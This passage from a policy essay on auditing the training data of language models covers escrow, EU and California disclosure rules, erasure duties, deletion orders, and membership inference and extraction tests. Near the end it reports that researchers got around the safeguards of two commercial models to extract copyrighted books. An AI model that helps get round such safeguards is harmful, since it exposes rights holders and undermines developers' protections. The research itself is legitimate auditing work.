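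If the developer, the custodian and a court each held one point, the custodian and the court could still open the copy after the developer closed. A thief who stole only one point could not read it. The protection is weaker during a search, when the parties have combined their points to rebuild the key and the decrypted text is on a working computer.

### Storage costs

In 2023, Chan and colleagues estimated that the text used to train large language models took up over five terabytes. Later collections are much bigger. The estimates below assume four bytes per token and a price of one dollar per terabyte per month, which is typical of the slowest cloud storage. The estimates for compressed scans use HathiTrust's average size per book, and those for uncompressed scans assume that each book has 300 pages of six by nine inches, scanned in colour at 300 pixels per inch.

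| Sealed material | Size of one copy | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | $720 |
| Page images of two million books, compressed | 90 terabytes | $1,080 |
| Page images of two million books, uncompressed | 8,750 terabytes | $105,000 |

Keeping three copies in separate places would triple these figures, to about $5,400 a year for the text and compressed scans together. Retrieving the data would cost extra. The larger expense would be the staff who test deposits, look after the keys and supervise searches, and a custodian would need money for them long after the developer had lost interest in the model.

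## Laws that require records and laws that require deletion

The EU's AI Act and California's disclosure law require developers to describe their training data, but not to keep it or place it in escrow. Privacy and copyright law can require them to delete the data. A developer could therefore obey all of these laws and leave an auditor with only a few pages of general description.

### Documentation under the AI Act

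The AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many tasks. The European Commission's official copy of the main provision, *Article 53*, lists four duties for companies that offer such models in the EU. They must document the model for regulators, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Developers of open-source models can skip the documentation for regulators and businesses, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

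*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires developers to document for regulators the type and origin of their training data, the number of data points, and how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data. It does not require a list of items or a copy of the data.

Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The code includes a documentation form. The developer ticks boxes for the data's broad origins, such as web crawling or user data, then writes about 300 words on how it obtained the data and another 300 on how it processed them. It also gives the amount of data to two significant figures. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the rounding alone could hide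 500 billion tokens, or nearly four million novels of 130,000 tokens each. The form has a space for a hash of the model but none for a hash of the training data.

Companies that sign the code must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, and must protect it from unintended changes. These rules don't cover the corpus itself, which the developer could delete as soon as it has filled in the form. They also do little against deliberate changes, which a trusted timestamp would reveal at almost no cost. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the documentation only if it asks, and must keep it confidential.

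### What the public summary leaves out

Outsiders have to rely on the summary that developers publish of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include for each kind of data.

| Origin of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of each large one, with a link if available; a general description of the others |
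| Data licensed from copyright owners | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages that the developer crawled | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | The services it came from |
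| AI-generated data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else, including books that the developer scanned | A narrative description |

A developer could therefore cover two million destroyed books in a sentence or two. The list of domains is more specific, but it gives only names such as example.com, not individual pages. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Someone whose site is too small for the list has to ask the developer, and the Commission encourages developers to answer but does not require it. Pages from Common Crawl don't count towards the list, because the template treats that archive as a public dataset.

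A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens would count as large. GPT-3's two book datasets together had 67 billion tokens, so this developer would not have to name either one if it classed them as public.

The European Commission justifies this level of detail by saying that the Act requires only a summary and protects trade secrets. This is a fair reading, since the Act describes the summary as comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. But some of the template's choices let developers withhold more than they need to protect trade secrets. For example, developers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*,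 by Open Future, a group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, criticises the template for accepting such broad ranges.

Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2, 2025. If they cannot find some of the information despite their best efforts, the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells them to state and justify the gap. A developer that destroyed both its data and its records before the Act applied can therefore comply by explaining that it no longer has them. This is reasonable because nobody can recreate the lost records, but the public cannot tell whether the information is really missing. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* also warns that developers may present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

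### What developers have published

The duty to publish summaries for new models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported finding no summaries from the leading developers. It reviewed five summaries, mostly of open-source models, and judged four good enough. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, got top marks, which suggests that a small team can manage the work.

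The larger companies seem to have published because enforcement was approaching. By August 7, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more were missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most summaries a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The group uses its own grading system, but some of the faults it lists are easy to check. No developer had named the websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl but didn't give the version. Each version contains different pages, and a publisher that knew the version could at least look up whether its pages were in the archive. Google covered whole families of models in one document, and OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

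Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Training data does not appear to be its first concern. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) predicted that it would begin with safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) then reported that the office had sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind formal requests about their security practices. When the office does review training-data summaries, it will check whether developers filled in the template correctly, not whether a particular book was in the data.

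The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendment postpones most rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. The duties in Article 53 did not change.

### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. An early version of the bill required "a description". Shen and colleagues traced the bill's passage and found that, after the industry objected, legislators weakened this wording and allowed developers to report the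 amount of data in ranges.

OpenAI responded with a short document that mentions public data, data from partners, and information from users and trainers. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, acknowledging that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or privacy.

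The law does not assign an agency to enforce it. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Authors could also sue under that statute, but only if the failure to disclose had cost them money, and they could not collect the penalties.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. It also argues that competitors would learn more from the disclosures than consumers would. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, largely because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. The statements from OpenAI and Google also weaken xAI's argument, since they reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor.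 But if such vague statements satisfy the law, xAI has a point that consumers gain little from it.

Bills in Congress would go further. Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025. It would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work obtain a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records that identify the works with certainty. If it did not, courts would presume it had copied the work unless it could show otherwise. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers, before releasing a model, to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they had used. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by January 3, 2027.

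| Law or bill | Must the developer keep the data? | What record must it have? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation | No | A description, which signatories of the code keep for ten years |
| AI Act, public summary | No | A description, with a partial list of datasets and domains |
| AB 2013 | No | A description |
| TRAIN Act (bill) | No | In practice a list of works, if it wants to answer a subpoena without keeping copies |
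| CLEAR Act (bill) | No | A notice of the copyrighted works used |

### Three gaps in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues group the weaknesses of such laws under three fallacies. Two of these are the *specification gap* and the *enforcement gap*. The specification gap is a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. For example, legislators promoted AB 2013 partly as a way to ease copyright and privacy problems, but an author cannot tell from a high-level summary whether a developer used her book. The enforcement gap arises when nobody has the power, money or expertise to check what developers publish. Shen and colleagues consider this gap worse in California than in the EU, where a single office can impose large fines.

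The *impact gap* remains even if the information is accurate, because disclosure may not change how anyone behaves. Consumers cannot switch to a model with better data if every leading model is trained on most of the web. Companies may also disclose so much that the information is not useful. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring sesame than for omitting it. Google's statement that its datasets "may" include copyrighted material similarly protects Google whatever the datasets contain.

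The impact gap matters less to an auditor than to a consumer. If a company stated that it used no pirated books and a hard drive of pirated books later turned up, the dated statement would be valuable evidence even if no customer had ever read it. To produce such evidence, a law should require statements specific enough to disprove, unlike "We use publicly available data."

### The duty to erase personal data

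The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable living people, and any large collection of web pages contains a lot of it. Under the principle of *storage limitation*, a company may keep such information in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, but the law does not set a number of years. CNIL, the French privacy regulator, accepts in its AI guidance that a developer may keep training data longer to allow audits or measure bias, if documentation or statistics about the data would not be enough. The principle therefore doesn't rule out keeping a sealed copy, but the developer would have to justify it and restrict access.

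People also have a *right to erasure*, which lets them ask a company to delete their data if, for instance, it no longer needs the data or had no right to use it. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. The exception for legal claims would cover a copy that a court has ordered a developer to preserve, but a developer would find it much harder to justify keeping an entire corpus in case somebody sues.

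The law is less clear about what a company must do with a model it has already trained. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, reports in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that when someone requests erasure, privacy teams delete the person's data from storage and exclude it from future training, but leave existing models alone. She argues that retraining would do little for one person's privacy if the training was lawful and tests show that the model does not reveal that person's data. She concedes that no regulator has tested this position in an enforcement case.

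In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that if a model was trained unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it, and the developer needs documentation to show this. A developer that has already destroyed the data may struggle to defend its model, because a test for leaks is more convincing if the tester knows which names and addresses to look for.

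### Orders to destroy copies and models

Under the Copyright Act, a US court can order the destruction of infringing copies and the items used to make them. The New York Times invokes this power in its lawsuit against OpenAI, asking the court to order the destruction of GPT models trained on its articles. The same part of the Act lets a court take custody of business records about infringing copies while a case is pending. A court could therefore secure a developer's manifest before ordering the developer to destroy the files.

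The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models since 2019, when it issued an order against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested data from Facebook users. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes the orders that followed. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC accused it of misleading users about their control over this and of keeping photos after they had deactivated their accounts. In 2021 it required the company to delete the photos and any models developed "in whole or in part" with them, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

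The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a face-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. A 2024 order required the company to delete the customers' photos and videos, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them.

Not every order goes this far. The camera company Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. In a case about children's recordings from Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, the company kept its existing models but could not use deleted recordings to improve them.

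Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's usual wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model even if only a tiny part of the training data was unlawful. A 130,000-token novel is about one part in 115 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but an author who could threaten to have the whole model destroyed over it could demand far more than it was worth. He thinks the FTC has used the remedy reasonably so far, but he wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much harm each side would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would work.

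The proposal is sensible, but a court could apply it only if it knew roughly how much unlawful data went into each model. A developer that had kept a manifest and a log of its training runs could show that the share was small, or that some models had used none of the data. Without those records, it would have to ask the court to accept its claims without evidence.

### Why a deletion needs a record

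To carry out an order like Everalbum's, a company has to know which accounts its users deactivated, which photos came from those accounts, and which models it trained on those photos. If nobody recorded the link between photos and models, the only safe way to comply is to delete every model that might be affected. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* similarly argues that a company cannot start removing data from a model without a documented trail of where its data came from, where it is and how it is used.

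LaLonde describes a technique in which a developer divides its data into parts, trains a small model on each, and combines the results. Suppose there are 100 parts and the developer must erase one person's records from one of them. If it has kept a list of which records are in which part, it has to retrain only one small model. If it has lost the list, it must search every part. If it has also deleted the data, it must retrain all 100 models on new data or leave the old ones in use.

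A company needs another set of records to show that it deleted the files. It can list the files and their hashes beforehand, log each deletion, and record when it overwrote the backups. An auditor can then check that every listed file has a log entry and search the company's disks for files with the same hashes. As with Anthropic's settlement, no document can prove that nobody kept an unlisted copy.

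The developer also has to avoid collecting the same data again. A crawler that revisits the website will download the deleted page again unless the developer has kept its address or a hash on a *suppression list*. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office recommends such lists in direct marketing, where a company keeps just enough information about people who have objected to its advertising to avoid contacting them again.

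### Whether a hash may survive erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to erasure, but it also requires developers to be able to show that they complied. If a woman asks a developer to erase a page about her, the record that proves the deletion may itself be personal data.

Regulators have warned that hashing does not make data anonymous, because outsiders can guess the inputs, as they can with hashed ISBNs. EU privacy regulators said this in a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, and the FTC's staff repeated it in 2024 in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. The warnings are most convincing for short identifiers such as phone numbers, but anyone can also hash a long page that is still online and confirm that the developer had it.

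In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may not be personal for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the people concerned, even if it remains personal for an organisation that can. A custodian that held only salted hashes might therefore fall outside the GDPR, while the developer that held the salts would still be covered. The Commission has proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR, but White & Case reported that the amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus on AI took effect. The privacy group noyb objects that such a test would let companies avoid the law by relying on their own account of what they can identify.

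The table applies these principles to the entries a developer might want to keep. Nobody has tested the answers in a case about training data.

| Entry kept after the page is erased | Is it still personal data? | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address containing a person's name | Yes | See that the page was listed |
| Unsalted hash of a phone number | Yes | Test any number |
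| Unsalted hash of a long page | Probably, while someone can link it to a surviving copy | Test a surviving copy |
| Salted hash, with the salt | Probably, for whoever holds the salt | Test a surviving copy |
| Salted hash, after destroying the salt | Probably not | Verify proofs for other items |
| Number of erased pages | No | Check totals |

Destroying the salt resolves much of the conflict. CNIL suggested something similar for blockchains in 2018, reasoning that with some kinds of commitment, nobody can recover or verify the committed data once the owner has deleted the information needed to check it. The remaining 32 bytes are meaningless by themselves, but they keep their place in the Merkle tree, so the published root and the proofs for every other item remain valid.

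Once the salt is destroyed, nobody can prove the woman's page was in the data, including the woman herself if she decides to sue. A custodian could reduce this risk by keeping the salt until the deadline for a lawsuit has passed and then destroying it. The exception for legal claims offers some support for this, especially if the woman agrees. The developer should delete any hashes of the page's individual sentences sooner, because a sentence that gives someone's name and street is much easier to guess than a whole page.

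Entries for published books raise fewer problems. A living author's name is also personal data, but it is already public, and authors are among the people most likely to need the list. A developer could reasonably argue that it needs the names to handle copyright claims.

### Presuming that a work was used

Some legislators want developers to bear the consequences of missing records. In April 2026 the French Senate unanimously passed a bill under which courts would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if a clue from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence. The bill then went to the National Assembly.

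In a resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament called for a presumption that would apply to developers that had not met their transparency duties. Axel Voss, the German member who drafted the text, originally proposed that developers should not be able to rebut the presumption, but the final version allows them to. The resolution has no legal force, because only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation.

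Supporters of a presumption against developers with missing records argue that the developer controls the evidence. An author cannot inspect a deleted corpus and may have only a few suspicious sentences from a chatbot. The presumption would also give developers a reason to keep better records, correcting the perverse incentive in Anthropic's case, where good catalogues exposed the company to a group claim.

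Opponents reply that it is hard to prove that something was not in a dataset, and that weak clues could lead to false findings. A chatbot may quote a novel because it trained on reviews of it. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that a language model can even produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. Small developers that rely on datasets assembled by others might have no way to rebut the presumption. A dishonest developer could rebut it with a false manifest, so courts would need to check the manifest against booksellers' invoices or other outside records.

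These objections are better reasons to limit a presumption than to reject it. The fairest version would apply only to models trained after the law took effect, since earlier developers had no warning to keep a list. It would also require stronger evidence of use than a short quotation. A developer could then rebut the presumption with an exclusion proof from a manifest it had committed to before training, supported by an audit of the training run. A court would still have to decide whether the copying was lawful, because a presumption of use does not establish whether the developer bought the book.

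The law would also have to protect developers that deleted text because a court or privacy regulator ordered them to. They could claim this protection by showing the order and the manifest entries they were allowed to keep. A developer that also deleted the manifest without being ordered to would have a much weaker claim.

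## Inferring the training data from the model alone

If a developer has deleted its corpus and kept no manifest, hashes or sealed sample, an investigator may still have access to the model. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere, and *membership inference* uses that difference to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) studied the method as a threat to privacy. One of the paper's datasets came from hospital records, where knowing that someone is in the data can reveal something about their health. Researchers still call these tests "attacks", though authors and regulators now hope to use them as evidence.

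### From a single loss to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test measures a model's loss on a text, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. But some texts are easy for any model to predict. A standard rental contract can have a lower loss than an experimental novel even if only the novel was in the training data.

Researchers have several ways to adjust a model's loss on a text for how predictable the text is. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with a common program called zlib, because predictable text compresses well. Another subtracts the loss of a second model, ideally one trained on similar data without the disputed text.

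The strongest tests use many such *reference models*. The investigator trains some on data that includes the disputed text *x* and others on data that leaves it out, then measures the loss of each on *x*. This gives two bell curves, one for each group. The score is a likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p_IN(loss on x) ÷ p_OUT(loss on x)

The ratio is the height of the "included" curve at the loss of the model under investigation, divided by the height of the "left out" curve at the same loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the losses average 2.90 when the text is included and 3.10 when it is left out, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the model under investigation has a loss of 2.95, the ratio is about 2.7, meaning that this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the developer trained on the text as if it did not.

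### What the error rates mean for a court

The investigator picks a cut-off score and flags every text above it as likely training data. The *true-positive rate* is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other texts that it flags. Researchers often summarise a test by its *AUC*, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

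A court would care most about the false-positive rate, because it is the chance of wrongly blaming a developer for using a book. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), US federal judges can consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how well membership inference tests detect training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. They fine-tuned a model with three billion weights three times on the same texts, which makes the texts easier to detect than a single pass would. The tests still caught only 4 to 6% of the training texts on average. The best test, which compares the model with a second model, caught 12 to 20%.

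Suppose authors ran a test with a 5% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate on 100,000 books, of which the developer had used 1,000. The test would correctly flag 50 books and wrongly flag 990, so about 95% of the accusations would be false. A positive result would be more useful for a single book that other evidence already makes suspicious, but it would raise the odds that the developer used the book only fivefold.

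### Results from 2024 to 2026

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests for whether a text was in the training data of Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. They could check the results because Pythia's training data is public and its developers had set some text aside from it. Except on computer code, no test reached an AUC of 0.6. They give two main explanations. Large models train on a huge amount of text and go through most of it about once, so each document leaves little trace. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the Wikipedia articles set aside also appeared in the training data.

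These tests used fairly little compute, so their failure left open whether better ones would succeed. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion weights. Most of the tests used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a pool of web pages, so about half of them had trained on any given page. With ordinary training, the likelihood-ratio test had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.70. In one experiment, training on the same pages ten times raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80.

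An investigator could hardly repeat this on a commercial model. Training 128 reference models of the same size would cost 128 times as much as training the original, and the investigator would also need the developer's methods and a corpus similar to the one the developer destroyed.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent comparison, tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. Two tests reached the best AUC of 0.68, and one of them was the zlib method from 2021. Results improved as the models grew from one billion to 13 billion weights but barely changed at 32 billion.

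The tests' performance varied widely between kinds of text. The eight better tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 0.62 on ordinary web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. On Olmo 3, the AUC for GSM8K was at least 0.95. These results are encouraging for safety evaluators who suspect that a developer trained on the questions in a maths test. They are less encouraging for authors, because the tests did poorly on most ordinary prose and Shi and colleagues did not include a collection of books.

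Near-copies cause further mistakes. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag items that only resemble training data, and they describe how a defendant could use this to discredit an auditor before a jury. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error. When they changed a few words in a training text, the tests confidently classified the new version as absent. Either error could be serious for an author, because the developer may have used a different edition from the one she tests. Ertan and colleagues found that a developer could also weaken the tests by rewording its training data.

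### Why nobody can calculate the false-positive rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't measure how often a test would wrongly accuse a commercial developer of using a particular novel, however strong the test's results. They would need to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left that novel out. The only way to find out is to train the model again without it, preferably many times, and outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the money to do that.

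Researchers therefore estimate the rate from other texts that they know were not in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each way of choosing them. Articles published after the developer collected its data are certainly absent, but they discuss newer events, so a test may only be distinguishing old news from new. Choosing articles from just before and just after the collection date reduces this problem but limits the test to recent articles. The developer may also have collected that newspaper's articles a year earlier than the rest of its data.

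An author could instead compare a published book with her unpublished drafts, but this can mislead because publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but on none of the novels, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the novels.

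The 2026 results support the objection. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of texts for quality, date and vocabulary, the AUC of one test changed by 0.42. On the same collection of web pages about maths, poor matching raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib test by 0.31, so an expert could not correct for it with a standard adjustment. Shi and colleagues could match the groups properly only because OLMo's training data is public, so they could search it to check that the comparison texts were absent. Nobody can make that check once a developer has destroyed its corpus.

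A membership test can still help an investigator decide where to look. If it ranks 10,000 books by how likely they are to have been in the training data, lawyers can ask about the top hundred first. A false positive then wastes some effort rather than causing a wrong verdict.

### Combining many texts

A newspaper may care more about whether a developer used its archive than about any one article. *Dataset inference*, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, compares a set of suspect texts with a held-out set from the same source.

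Weak signals from many articles can add up to a strong one. Suppose a test has an AUC of only 0.55 on single articles. If the scores of published and held-out articles follow bell curves of equal width, their averages differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 articles of each kind, random variation would produce a gap that large about once in 30,000 tries.

That figure is reliable only if the held-out set is comparable to the published articles. Unpublished drafts are usually less polished, and the other objections to drafts also apply. A large publisher might have enough comparable unpublished material, but a novelist with three books would not. Even a valid result would show only that the developer used some of the archive, not which articles.

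### Text planted before publication

A publisher that plans ahead can avoid the problem with random text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the publisher measures the model's loss on the real number and on other numbers that it could have drawn. If the developer never used the article, the real number is nothing special, and its position in the ranking is a matter of luck. If the publisher treats a place in the best *k* of *N* possible numbers as proof, then

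false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

If the real number has the lowest loss among 1,000 candidates, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in 1,000. The calculation requires no knowledge of the developer's data or methods. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues have proposed a similar idea called "copyright traps".

The number must be truly random, and there must be no reason for anyone to repeat it elsewhere, so Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the page's code. The publisher also has to prove which number it drew. Otherwise it could search for a number that the model happens to predict well and claim to have planted it. A timestamped hash of the list of numbers, made before publication, would prevent this.

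A positive result is strong evidence, but a negative one is weak, because software that extracts the text of a page may discard anything hidden, and a model may retain no trace of a number that appeared once. The method also doesn't work for books already in print.

*Watermarking* hides a random signal in the wording of a text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software that writes or rewrites the text uses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text will also use them more often. According to Zhang and colleagues, investigators can detect this even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. This might be useful if a company fine-tuned a model on a competitor's output. It would not help a novelist, whose book is a tiny part of a large corpus and who might not want software to change her wording.

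### Using the order of training

The random shuffling of training data can serve the same purpose as a planted number. Liu and Sharma note that researchers including Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) have found that a language model retains a rough trace of the order of its training data. The later a text comes in training, the better the final model tends to predict it. Someone with the recorded order can check whether the model's losses on the texts correlate with it. They should not if the model came from an unrelated run, because the order was random. With 10,000 texts, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than 0.03.

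The test is mainly useful to a developer who suspects someone has copied its model. An auditor could also use it to check a surviving record. If a developer had deleted its corpus but kept the seed and a manifest, the auditor could find copies of some of the listed web pages and test whether the model's losses on them match their recorded positions. The developer must have fixed the order beforehand, since it could otherwise sort the pages by loss and present the result as the original order. If nobody recorded the order, the test can't be used. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test looks for a similar effect in checkpoints saved during training, where it is easier to detect.

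### Recovering passages from books

The most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on a text is a long passage of it that the model reproduces. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes *memorisation*, where the weights contain a text in some form, from *extraction*, where someone gets the model to output it. The usual minimum for a claim of extraction is an exact match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. If there were only two plausible choices for each of those words, there would be about 137 billion possible passages. A model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance, so an investigator doesn't need to retrain it to estimate the false-positive rate.

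In 2025 Cooper and colleagues studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening prompt, but the models they tested had not memorised most books.

Commercial models are harder to study because they run on the developer's computers and have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two complied, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. To avoid counting coincidences, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the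 book almost exactly. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by how much they memorised. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. These are famous books, and the team chose most of the 13 because Llama had memorised them well. Even so, most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had collected their data, and recovered none of it.

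Looser counting can produce much higher figures. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models, after fine-tuning on other books, reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, such as "two cups on the table". The prompts were detailed summaries of the passages, so they could have revealed some of the wording. For each book, the models also wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which gave them many chances to match a common phrase. The study had no control to show how many matches would appear for a book the models had never trained on.

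Cooper has published competing measurements, but the objection is sound. It matters because people considering lawsuits had asked him about the paper. He accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real. These matches show that the developers trained on the passages, but not that the models can reproduce most of a book.

Apart from its use in auditing, a recovered passage may matter to a court deciding whether the model itself contains a copy of the work. This is separate from whether the developer copied the work for training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that defendants in the US training cases concede that they copied the works into their training data and argue that this was fair use. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court has ruled that a model can contain a copy, in a case about song lyrics that is under appeal. In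 2025, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training images.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Models memorise only some of their training data, and an investigator can recover only some of what they memorise. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on a model whose training data they knew. Of the 1,000 texts that their test considered most likely to be in the data, 713 were. They could not recover any of the 713 in a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

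A commercial model's safeguards can also make extraction fail. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so the 4% in the table measures how far the team got before the refusal, not how much of the book the model had memorised. The team recovered none of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, from any of the four models. The book is in Books3, so a developer could easily have trained on it, but the failed extraction doesn't show whether any of them did.

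### Which audit questions the model can answer

| Audit question | Evidence from the model alone | Evidence from good records |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strong if a long passage or planted text is found, otherwise weak | Inclusion proof |
| Exclusion | None that is reliable | Exclusion proof, if the list is complete |
| Completeness | Can reveal a missing item but can't show that nothing is missing | Outside records and an audit of the training run |
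| Lawful acquisition | Almost none | Invoices and hashes that identify the copy |
| Causation | Shows at most that the model retains the text | Shows when the model trained on the text |

Even strong evidence that a text was in the training data does not identify the file it came from. For all but the four books that Claude reproduced almost whole, Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data. A nearly complete novel probably came from a full copy, but the text would usually be the same whether the developer bought or pirated that copy.

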